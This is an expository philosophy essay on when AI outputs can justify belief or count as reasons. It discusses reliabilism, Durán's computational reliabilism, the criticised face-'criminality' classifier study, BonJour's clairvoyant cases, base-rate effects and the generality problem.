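# When an AI System's Outputs Count as Justified or as Giving Reasons

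## What it means for an output to be justified or to give a reason

The epistemology of artificial intelligence deals with what people can know or reasonably believe on the basis of a computer system's outputs, and with whether such a system can have reasons of its own. Most recent work is about learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Their outputs include labels, scores, predicted protein structures and pages of text. People act on these outputs, often without being able to follow the steps that led to them. Philosophers who write about this have taken the words "justified" and "reason" from older debates about human belief and action, where both words already had several senses. An argument about machines can therefore easily shift from one sense to another.

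Consider a hospital that runs its chest scans through an image classifier, a learned system that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier flags one scan as showing a tumour, and a doctor sees the flag. There are four questions to ask about it:

1. Does the output give the doctor a reason to believe that there is a tumour?
2. Is the output itself justified?
3. Did the system produce the output for a reason?
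4. Does the system give reasons, as a radiologist does who reports a tumour and can defend the report?

An output can give someone a reason to believe something even if the system that produced it had no reasons of its own. When a working clinical thermometer reads 39 degrees, the nurse has an excellent reason to believe that the patient has a fever. But the thermometer did not reach 39 by considering anything, and it cannot give further support for the reading if the nurse doubts it. It is odder to ask whether the reading itself is "justified", because justification ordinarily belongs to beliefs and a thermometer presumably has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts that the philosopher David Armstrong compared beliefs to thermometer readings in 1973, saying that a belief can reliably indicate the truth much as a thermometer reliably indicates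 the temperature. His comparison explains what is good about some beliefs, but it does not imply that thermometers have beliefs.

One can also treat a person as an instrument. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, describes using someone's beliefs simply as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. For example, a doctor who has noticed that a colleague is nearly always right about lung scans may rely on that track record without ever asking for the colleague's grounds.

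Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, borrow a sharper version of the contrast from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A parrot has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it faces something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. When a person says the same words, the listener can also use what the person said as a premise and hold the speaker to it. Sparrow and Flenady class the outputs of AI systems with the squawk, and conclude that a machine's "assertion" by itself gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until a person vouches for it. They allow that someone may form beliefs based on a machine's record over time, but hold that person responsible for doing so. Still, they draw their conclusion about the doctor's reasons from a premise about who can give reasons. That inference needs an argument,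 because a reliable correlation was enough to make the thermometer reading good evidence.

### Justified beliefs and justified outputs

A belief is epistemically justified when someone holds it in a way that is proper with respect to truth. Other merits, such as being comforting, don't count toward this kind of justification. A justified belief can be false. For example, a doctor who trusts a careful laboratory report may be wrong and still have believed as she should.

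Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* distinguishes two senses of having a justification, both defined in terms of reasons. A person has propositional justification for a claim if she has sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not she believes it. Her belief in the claim is doxastically justified if she has those reasons and the belief is appropriately connected to them.

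Turri illustrates the difference in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* with two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not. Both follow the trial of a Mr. Mansour closely, and the evidence gives both of them good reason to think him guilty. Both correctly conclude that he is guilty, Miss Knowit because of the evidence and Miss Not because he looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified, and only she knows that Mansour did it. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation, and Miss Not's belief lacks this relation to the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers most often analyse it as a kind of causation.

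Turri uses the jurors to argue that basing a belief on good evidence is not enough to justify it either. Another juror, Miss Improper, knows that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. She infers his guilt from these facts, but she thinks they show guilt because of a tea-leaf reading, so her belief is unjustified. Turri compares her to a carpenter who has the best tools and lumber but builds the deck badly.

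The scan classifier can go wrong in both of these ways, or in similar ones. The image may contain ample signs of a tumour while the classifier responds to a mark that one scanner prints in the corner. Even if an engineer shows that the output did depend on the tumour, it may have depended on it in the wrong way.

It is less clear what it would mean for the output itself, rather than someone's belief, to be justified. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out when "a human agent" is justified in believing an algorithm's output, so the justification belongs to the scientist or the doctor. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, hold that people may be justified in accepting a model's outputs even though the model lacks reasons "in the strict sense" for them.

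An output can be justified in the way a belief is only if it expresses a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical accounts of belief allow language agents to have beliefs. These agents are programs that use a language model to plan and that store their goals and plans as sentences. If believing something means having an inner representation with that content and the right causal powers, the stored English sentences would qualify as beliefs. Philosophers who tie belief to the particular inner organisation of human minds may disagree, because these programs are organised so differently. On most of these accounts, a scan classifier is a much weaker candidate for having beliefs. When an output doesn't express a belief, "the output is justified" is best read as shorthand for the claim that anyone who believed it because the system produced it would be justified in doing so.

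The doctor can also lose a justification she once had, for instance if she learns that the scanner was out of calibration that morning. Information that removes or weakens a justification is called a defeater. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that a user may rationally defer to a system only if, among other things, the system has demonstrated reliability and fits the domain. It also counts deference as irrational if the system cannot accommodate defeaters that a competent human would recognise. On this account, a user who withholds trust from a system with a poor record is responding to evidence.

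### Internalism and externalism

Suppose two doctors in different hospitals have exactly the same training, memories and experiences, and each sees the same tumour flag from a classifier on the same kind of screen. One hospital's classifier is excellent. The other's became very unreliable overnight, and nobody there has had any sign of it. Are the doctors equally justified in believing that their patients have tumours?

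An internalist about justification answers yes. Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, hold that if two possible individuals are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent. Other internalists hold that only what a thinker can find out by reflection bears on what she is justified in believing. Externalists deny that justification depends wholly on such things. On their view, the state of the second hospital's classifier may matter even though the doctor is unaware of it. Externalists can count inner conditions too, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* classes as externalist any view on which justification depends on a mixture of inner and outer conditions. The same entry explains that many internalists confine their thesis to propositional justification because whether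 a belief really rests on a given reason may depend on causes that the thinker cannot inspect.

The word "internal" can be confusing when applied to machines because it has two meanings. Durán calls an approach internalist if it justifies an output by exposing the functions and variables that produced it, because the justification then comes from inside the algorithm. In the older debate, "internal" means internal to the thinker's perspective. In that sense, the numbers inside a classifier are external to a doctor using it unless she learns about them.

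### Reasons for, and reasons why

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone believed or acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in child obesity would still count in favour of the tax, but it would not be her reason for introducing it.

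Motivating and normative reasons can each be present without the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief. The jumper has a motivating reason but no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and the jumper hasn't noticed, there is also a normative reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate the jumper, who is unaware of it.

The fact that explains an action may be neither a reason in favour of it nor something the agent considered in deciding to act. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so no infidelity counts in favour of what he does. The fact that he believes it explains the killing, but he deliberates about her supposed infidelity, not about his own belief. A reason explanation cites the considerations in the light of which someone acted or believed something, and many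 good explanations are not of this type. An engineer can in principle explain any output of a learned system by listing the input and every calculation that followed. To say that some consideration, such as the shape of the shadow on the scan, was the system's reason is a further claim.

Philosophers disagree about how much more this takes, even for people. Warren Quinn described a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing in favour of doing so, and many philosophers have concluded that he does not act for a reason. A classifier that returns "tumour" whenever certain patterns appear seems rather like him. Other philosophers point out that animals and young children seem to act for reasons without being able to represent anything as a good reason. Recent papers on language models are similarly divided. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current models arguably respond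 to reasons to some degree, because a model could not manage demanding conversations without keeping track of what its users want. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats a system's capacities as secondary. It holds that people assess a model's outputs within their own practice of holding one another to what they say, and that the model takes no part in this practice.

Reasons for belief and reasons for action appear to involve the same relation, that of counting in favour of something. The fact that an election is coming can be a reason both to register to vote and to fear that things will get worse. Reason relations are relations of supporting, implying, excluding or defeating that hold between claims or states. For example, if a thing is made entirely of copper, that implies that it conducts electricity and excludes its being made entirely of aluminium. Wilfrid Sellars called the network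 of these justifying relations the space of reasons, an idea Brandom takes from him.

### Training and opacity

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use an imaginary example to explain how a learned system is made. Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage. A system called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down with no human directly involved. SmartCredit began as a general-purpose neural network with ten layers of 128 small units. Each unit applies a mathematical function to a list of numbers and passes the result on. About 150,000 connections join the units, and each has a weight that fixes how much one unit's result affects the next. The programmers took millions of old credit cases, each with the score a human assessor had given it. They ran the cases through the network, measured how far its scores fell from the assessors', and had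 the program adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network's scores came close to the assessors'. With different training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

Lucie wants to know whether she got a score of 550 because of her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank hides nothing from her. It can show her the list of about 100,000 numbers that represents her, point to the one that records her income, and let her watch the calculation run. But no one at the bank can say how the network weighed one item against another, because the answer is spread over millions of operations, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

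An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow or survey its steps from input to output. Durán distinguishes two ways of understanding opacity. The first attributes it to the method, which has so many interacting parts that little can be said about why it behaves as it does. The second attributes it to human limits, since no person or group can know which functions, variables and data are relevant to a given output. Neither kind is the same as secrecy, so publishing the system's weights would not remove either.

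### Four cases and three criteria

The scan classifier and the loan scorer differ in what makes an output correct. The classifier's output is correct if it matches whether the patient has a tumour, which a biopsy can usually settle. SmartCredit, the loan scorer, was trained to agree with past assessors, so a score can match its training target perfectly and still be wrong about whether Lucie would repay.

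A language model, a learned system that produces text, may write out its working before it answers a problem in arithmetic or diagnosis. The working looks like a statement of reasons, and a reader can judge whether the steps support the conclusion. But the reader cannot tell from the steps alone whether they led the model to its answer.

A learned system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a separate program, the proof checker, can test whether each line follows from what came before by the permitted rules. A mathematician can accept the theorem on this basis without knowing anything about how the system found the proof.

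Philosophers have applied three main criteria to such cases. The reliabilist criterion is whether the process that produced the output tends to produce true outputs. The causal criterion is whether a consideration that supports the output also helped to cause it in the right way. The functional criterion is whether the system is doing what design or training selected it to do, and whether its outputs change as the relevant considerations change.

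## Justification by reliability

### Process reliabilism

The reliabilist criterion comes from a theory of human belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory's most discussed form, process reliabilism, to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Suppose Peter works out that 2 + 2 = 4 by counting. Counting small numbers nearly always gives the right answer, so his belief is justified even if he has not first proved that counting is reliable.

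The word "tends" excludes luck. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, repeat Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A bad machine may happen to make a cup that tastes just like one from a good machine, but the good machine's next cup is more likely to be good. Reliability is a feature of a type of process over many uses, and philosophers call the difficulty of picking out the right type the generality problem.

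Process reliabilism suits opaque systems because it does not require the believer to understand the process. Someone who sees that a door is shut is justified in believing it, although few people can say how the eye and brain produce the belief. Smart and colleagues add a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which a novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly believe they are seeing a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert matches the bird against a large memory of species, which is a reliable process even though she could not describe how it works. A classifier that has learned from millions of bird pictures resembles the expert in this respect. Smart and colleagues think that people who rely on such systems have already implicitly adopted reliabilism.

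A process may be reliable only in some surroundings. Dragonflies find water by polarised light. Oil polarises light far more strongly than water, so dragonflies also land in pools of oil and get stuck. Similarly, an image classifier that is accurate on pictures like those in its training set can fail on ordinary scenes.

Durán and Formanek use reliabilism to answer a sceptical argument about computer simulations. Nobody could check every step of a large simulation, so if justification required this, nobody would be justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek reject that requirement and hold that scientists are justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process.

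### Two definitions

Durán has since extended this view, which he calls computational reliabilism, from simulations to learned systems. He sets it against justification by transparency, and gives a definition of each:

- **Transparency.** A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case (a) someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and (b) the person has reasons or other support for believing that this was the path.
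- **Computational reliabilism.** A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

Both definitions attribute justification to a person rather than to the machine. The first requires her to have reasons for a belief about the algorithm's path, while the second, read literally, requires only that she believe the output, because its other conditions all concern the system and its makers.

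Durán uses "true" loosely, to include outputs that are scientifically valid, represent a fact about the world, or are adequate for the purpose at hand. He counts a system as reliable if it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up, so a good record so far is not enough.

### Three types of indicator

Reliability indicators are the tests, methods and practices that support the claim that a system is reliable. Durán sorts them into three types, the first of which is technical performance. For example, a program that forecasts the course of a patient's disease has an indicator of this type if its forecasts match the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. His example of a system that lacked such indicators is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its makers did not test the software enough to catch bugs that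 led to radiation overdoses. The error messages were cryptic, the operators had not learned how to respond to them, and the machine had no backup mechanism to contain a software failure.

The second type is scientific practice, which covers expert knowledge and the use of accepted concepts and theories in the system. BenevolentAI searches biomedical data and research papers and organises the results as a graph of relations among diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The graph showed, among other things, that baricitinib inhibits a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. Durán compares this with an imaginary BenevolentAI\* that picks a drug from patterns in the data alone, with no accepted biology built in. He calls that approach "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks its outputs are less well justified.

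Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability, meaning the debate and testing through which a community comes to accept or reject a system's outputs. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The original team largely agreed, and research on the drug continued. Durán also gives the example of a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but physicians tend to assume that such a forecast is based on the same care for every patient, and the data reflected differences in care.

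Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, and he expects them to change as methods improve. Some seem to make a system more reliable, as when testing finds a bug and an engineer fixes it, while others only help people judge how reliable it is. The objections to baricitinib, for example, changed what people had reason to think of the output BenevolentAI had already given, without changing the output itself.

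### The face classifier

Durán applies his definitions to a system that sorts photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Wu and Zhang (2016) describe the experiment and reply to its critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars. A web crawler gathered 1,126 of these, which they labelled non-criminal. Of the 730 men they counted as criminals, 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied the other 400 photographs. Wu and Zhang cut out the faces, converted them to greyscale and trained four kinds of classifier on them. The best, a convolutional neural network (a type of learned system common in image recognition), had an AUC of 0.9540.

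AUC stands for "area under the curve". A classifier of this kind gives each photograph a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off above which photographs are labelled "criminal". A lower cut-off correctly labels more criminals but also mislabels more non-criminals. The curve plots the share of criminals correctly labelled against the share of non-criminals mislabelled, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen criminal's photograph gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

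Durán misreads the network's AUC of 0.9540 as meaning that it classified about 95% of faces correctly. AUC measures how well the scores rank pairs of photographs, while the share of correct labels also depends on the cut-off. A network that ranked every criminal above every non-criminal would have an AUC of 1, but if its cut-off were so low that it labelled everyone "criminal", only 39% of its labels on these photographs would be right. Wu and Zhang report an accuracy of 89.51% for their network. Labelling every photograph "non-criminal" would have given an accuracy of 61%.

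Even 89.51% says little about how far to believe the label "criminal" when the network applies it to a man in the street. Wu and Zhang make this point themselves in their reply. They assume that the network catches 89% of criminals, mislabels 7% of other men, and works in a population where 0.36% are criminals. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a man with the label is a criminal is then

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044,

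or about 4.4%. On the same assumptions, about 93% of all the network's labels would be correct, because nearly everyone is innocent and the network usually says so. A reliabilist who wants to know whether to believe an accusation should therefore look at how often the accusations are true. The overall accuracy can be high while most of them are false.

All of this assumes that the network would do as well on new faces as on the collected photographs. To show that it had not merely memorised them, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two groups could explain the earlier result. The test is good evidence against memorisation. But the random labels also no longer matched the sources of the photographs, so the test does not rule out that the network had originally learned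 to tell police pictures from web pictures.

Bowyer, King and colleagues argue in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020) that this is the likely explanation. In Wu and Zhang's data, every "criminal" photograph came from one kind of source and every "non-criminal" photograph from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the label perfectly. To show the danger, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 photographs from a standard collection of faces. It separated held-out photographs from the two sets with 95.86% accuracy. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them "criminal".

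That experiment used other photographs, so it doesn't prove what Wu and Zhang's network had learned. Wu and Zhang had used ordinary identity photographs instead of mugshots and tried to remove traces of the cameras. When they added enough visual noise to mask such traces, the network's accuracy dropped, but only to 76.88%. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth also did far better than chance.

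The sources differed in their purpose as well as their cameras. According to Wu and Zhang, the criminals' pictures were government-issued, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites. Some critics saw hints of a smile in the average non-criminal faces. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues did not see smiles, but they did find those faces more relaxed. Two of the three facial measurements that Wu and Zhang found most predictive concern the mouth. They concede that they did not control for such faint expressions or for social class, and they guess that controlling for class would have lowered the accuracy. It seems quite likely that the network was partly detecting the occasion on which each picture was taken.

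### What makes the outputs unjustified

Durán holds that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing someone is a criminal based on facial traits, "regardless of how accurate their algorithm is". He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move, and that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing convenient data and adjusting a network's settings. He adds that the system's categories "criminal" and "non-criminal" had no connection to criminology, psychology or law, although what counts as a crime depends on many social facts. Transparency would not help either, in his view, because justifying an output by citing the same functions that computed it would be circular.

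These are good reasons not to trust the network, but they do not support the words "regardless of how accurate", which also fit poorly with Durán's own definition. Suppose a network passes every test. Over many years, it labels random samples of people from many countries, photographed by new photographers with new cameras, and 99% of those it labels "criminal" turn out to have committed serious crimes. Nobody can explain why. Goldman's process reliabilism would count a belief based on the network's label as justified. The belief would also seem to be justified if a reliable system is defined as one whose outputs are true most of the time.

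Durán might reply that his notion of truth includes scientific value, so a system with no basis in science cannot be reliable however often its labels are correct. But the belief in question is that this person has committed a crime, and that can be true even if no theory explains the connection with the face. He might also cite the last part of his definition and say that the makers failed to follow the right indicators. Following those indicators would then be a separate condition of justification, and reliability would no longer determine whether the belief is justified.

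Durán's discussion of BenevolentAI\* suggests a better answer. He allows that researchers could be justified in believing in a drug picked by mere data analysis once they had related it to what is known about the disease and clinical trials had shown that it works. He adds that the reliability then shifts to the people who reinterpret the output. Even so, trials mainly test whether a drug works, and researchers can learn that it does before they know why. If such testing can help justify belief in an unexplained drug, it is hard to see why it could never do the same for an unexplained label.

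The simplest account of the case is that the outputs were unjustified because the process was unreliable outside the collected photographs, or at least because nobody had shown that it was reliable there. The reliability condition is enough to reach this verdict. The scientific indicators matter as evidence about whether a system meets that condition. With no theory to connect faces and crime, a researcher should have suspected that a strikingly high score reflected something about the pictures. A preprint of Durán's chapter said that computational reliabilism does not assess reliability "exclusively" by predictive accuracy, and the published version drops that word. The preprint's weaker claim was better, since the published chapter still lists high accuracy among the indicators of the first type.

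### Norman, Truetemp and the unexplained classifier

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection to reliabilism, using an imagined character named Norman. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Process reliabilism seems to imply that this belief is justified. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational, because from Norman's point of view it would be an accident if it were true.

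In another of BonJour's cases, a clairvoyant called Samantha holds the same belief despite good evidence that the President is elsewhere. Reliabilists can handle this case by adding that a belief from a reliable process loses its justification if the believer has a defeater. Norman's case is harder because he has no evidence against his belief.

Keith Lehrer's example is closer to computing. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and causes him to have correct thoughts about it. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denies that he knows it.

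A case like Norman's could easily arise in a hospital. Suppose a technician installs a tumour classifier overnight and tells nobody. In the morning, a new box on a doctor's screen reads "tumour", and she believes it. The classifier is excellent, so her belief is justified by Durán's second definition, yet many people would say she should have asked what the box was. Doctors usually know that the hospital approved a system, and they may have seen it perform well. Norman lacks that kind of information, and if it is what makes ordinary trust reasonable, then reliability alone is not enough.

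Some philosophers reject the objection. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's cases depend on a highly questionable idea of what makes someone epistemically rational and responsible. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, argues that the cases depend on the mistaken assumption that a person's perspective is easily separated from her psychological processes. Wallis's reply may work for clairvoyance, but it is less helpful for the hospital case, where the classifier is plainly separate from the doctor's mind.

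A reliabilist can also distinguish the doctor's belief that the patient has a tumour from her belief that the new program is reliable, and say that perhaps only the first is justified. This is consistent but awkward. If a colleague asked the doctor why she believed there was a tumour, she could cite the program but couldn't say why anyone should believe it. In a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, BonJour allows that externalism may offer a conception of justification, but insists that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion". If he is right, the unexplained program could give the doctor a justified belief without her having a reason for it.

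### Whether users must know the indicators

Computational reliabilism can answer the objection more directly by requiring users to know something about the indicators. Durán and Formanek partly do this. They drop the requirement that a scientist justify her method before she can be justified in believing its result, but they still require justification for the methods used to show that the simulation is reliable. A researcher who thinks that a particular testing procedure is reliable has to give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek add that each such method needs support from other reliable methods, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

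Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend the view to people who work with AI systems, such as a dermatologist who consults a program when judging whether a skin lesion is malignant. According to their definition, a patient is justified in accepting the joint verdict if and only if this way of working together is reliable for the task. The definition doesn't require the patient to know that it is reliable. But they also call the indicators "defeasible evidence" of reliability, and say that identifying them is "key to justifying" a user's belief in an output. Evidence normally helps to justify someone's belief only if she has it herself or gets it from someone she can trust.

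Ferrario and colleagues are most interested in complementarity, an indicator that a human and an AI system achieve when together they make smaller errors than either would alone. They call it "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability. A pair can be reliable without it if the program makes no errors, since there is then nothing to improve, and two poor judges can achieve it while remaining unreliable. Complementarity is also hard to achieve in practice. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which human-AI teams often did better than humans alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two partners on prediction tasks.

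Ferrario and colleagues give the example of Jack, a mathematics student who does his exercises with a language model that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tests unusual cases and checks the results against his textbooks. A classmate, Lloyd, has forgotten his homework and asks Jack for help. Ferrario and colleagues say that Lloyd has reasons to accept the answers because Jack and the model have a good record together. They do not say whether Lloyd knows about this record. If he does not, he resembles Norman, but if he does, that knowledge appears to be part of his justification.

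Computational reliabilists could reasonably accept this and require users to have some evidence of the indicators. The view would then be partly internalist, because two users of the same system could differ in justification depending on what each knew about it. It would remain partly externalist, because a doctor with excellent evidence about a classifier that had failed undetected would still lack justification. Users would need to know about test results, approvals or a track record, but not how the system works, so the change would not bring back a transparency requirement.

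Many patients would find the requirement hard to meet, since they know almost nothing about the systems behind their diagnoses. Ferrario and colleagues propose a checklist on which developers would report, among other things, the conditions of use, the evidence of performance and the arrangements for monitoring and updates. They intend it for patients and managers as well as regulators. Most patients will never read such a list, but they can rely on a doctor or a regulator who has. Their justification then rests partly on other people's testimony, as most patients' trust in blood tests already does.

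### Epistemic and moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify people in believing a model's output, but deny that it is enough to justify using the model for decisions that seriously affect someone's life. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners on how likely they are to commit another crime, or more accurately, to be arrested again. Courts and other authorities may use the score when deciding whether to release a prisoner.

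Smart and colleagues think that a morally justified decision has to be open to challenge and that someone has to be answerable for it, and they argue that a reliable black box meets neither condition. A prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances and have it reconsider. The model may predict quite accurately how many prisoners in a group of 10,000 will be arrested again, but it cannot explain why this prisoner is likely to be one of them. It also cannot take responsibility, which remains with the people who build and use it. Smart and colleagues recommend surrounding such models with a "moral wrapper" of human procedures through which people can contest a result and hold someone to account.

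A reliabilist can agree with all of this, because reliabilism is a theory of when beliefs are justified. A judge could be fully justified in believing that a prisoner has a 60% chance of being arrested again and still be wrong to keep him in prison for that reason. Whether she may do so depends on what he deserves, what he is entitled to say in his defence and what else she could do. Smart and colleagues draw the same distinction between belief and action, so their argument is best read as a limit on what reliabilism can settle, and it gives no reason to reject reliabilism about belief.

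The two questions overlap in practice. Suppose the prisoner has recently had a stroke and can barely walk. If the model can't take this into account, its score is a poor guide to his case, and a judge who knows about the stroke has a defeater for the belief as well as a moral reason to set the score aside. Giving the prisoner a right to challenge the score would treat him fairly and also help the judge avoid a false belief. But some moral objections would remain even if the predictions were perfect. If the imaginary face classifier were right 99% of the time when it labelled someone a criminal, a police officer might be justified in believing the label, but it would still be wrong to imprison anyone for his face.

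## Which cases count when reliability is measured

Suppose the scan classifier has been right on 96% of all the scans it has processed, on 91% of those from one hospital, and on 70% of those from patients with scars from an old lung infection. (These figures are invented.) The doctor's patient is at that hospital and has such scars, so the patient's scan belongs to all three groups. A reliabilist says the doctor is justified in believing the output if the process behind it is reliable, but can't say whether the doctor is justified without first choosing which success rate to use.

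This is the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) illustrates it with Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process that caused her belief happened only once, but it belongs to countless repeatable types. These include vision, judging a tree by its leaves, and judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last is generally a poor method, although the obstruction here is a window.

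Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution to the generality problem. It must give a general rule for picking process types, because a philosopher who picks them case by case can always find one that gives the verdict she wanted. The rule's verdicts must be plausible. The solution must remain a form of reliabilism, so it cannot just sort beliefs into those with adequate evidence and those without. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts the problem among the main challenges to the theory.

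The philosopher Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of this problem, because people often defend a belief by citing the reliability of the reasoning behind it. A doctor who says she trusts a program because it is right 95% of the time has to be able to say which cases the 95% refers to, whatever her theory of justification.

### A positive result for a rare condition

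Imagine a test for a condition that affects 1% of people. The test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that 90% of people with the condition get a positive result, and 90% specificity, meaning that 90% of people without it get a negative one. If 10,000 people take this invented test, the expected results are:

| Result | Have the condition | Do not have it | Share of results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
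| Positive | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Negative | 10 | 8,910 | 99.9% |
| All results | 100 | 9,900 | 90% |

Someone with a positive result should go by the 8.3%. The 90% is an average over all results, most of which are negative, and hers is positive. If she believes every positive result, she will be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Reliabilists disagree about how high a success rate has to be, but no reasonable threshold is that low. The face classifier's positive results were unreliable for the same reason.

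The 8.3% figure can also be the wrong one to use. If a specialist clinic gives the test only to people with symptoms, and half of them have the condition, then 90% of its positive results are correct. A positive result from the clinic belongs both to the group of all positive results from this test and to the group of positive results from this test at this clinic, and the second group is clearly the better guide to whether the result is correct. So far the rule seems to be to use the narrower group, but it is not obvious how narrow the group should be.

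A high success rate can also come from the background statistics alone. Since 99% of people do not have the condition, a "test" that always said "negative" would be right more often than the real one. Adler (2005) bases an objection to reliabilism on this in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*. A factory knows that exactly one in every thousand of its widgets is defective. A lazy inspector stamps every widget "OK" without testing it, so 99.9% of his verdicts are right. His colleague Jones tests each widget with a detector and is wrong 0.3% of the time. Adler holds that Jones can know that a widget is sound and that the lazy inspector cannot, despite the lazy inspector's better record.

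The comparison changes if one counts only the verdicts of "OK". If Jones's error rate is the same for sound and defective widgets, about 99.9997% of her "OK" verdicts are right, compared with 99.9% of the lazy inspector's. (Her "Defect" verdicts are right only about a quarter of the time.) So a reliabilist can explain why her "OK" is worth more. Still, 99.9% is a very high rate, and the lazy inspector would have stamped a defective widget the same way. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that background statistics can virtually guarantee the reliability of some algorithms, and distinguishes being justified in believing an output from knowing that it is true. This distinction seems the right response to the lazy inspector, who has good grounds for betting that any given widget is sound but has learned nothing about the one he is stamping.

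### Wide and narrow ranges

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, uses AI systems to argue that reliability is a local matter. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A belief that someone forms by accepting an AI system's output is justified only if that process is reliable.
2. People sometimes form justified beliefs in this way.
3. Over all possible inputs, virtually every learned system is unreliable.
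4. No acceptable definition of the process type is narrow enough to exclude the inputs on which the system fails.
5. Therefore, reliability has to be measured over only some of the cases that fall under the type.

Buijsman supports the third step with the failures of image classifiers. Many possible inputs are meaningless static, and most classifiers cannot label an input as nonsense. Classifiers also fail on realistic pictures. In one experiment Buijsman cites, a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misidentified them in 97% of possible poses, for example mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

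One could object that reliability never depended on all possible inputs. Conee and Feldman adopt a definition based on situations "of the sort we typically encounter", and few people run a classifier on static. Buijsman's best reply concerns programs that judge a person's gender from a photograph. Researchers found accuracy of about 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the worst-served group. All of these faces are typical inputs, yet an average over them would make a program look worse than it is for white men and much better than it is for the worst-served group.

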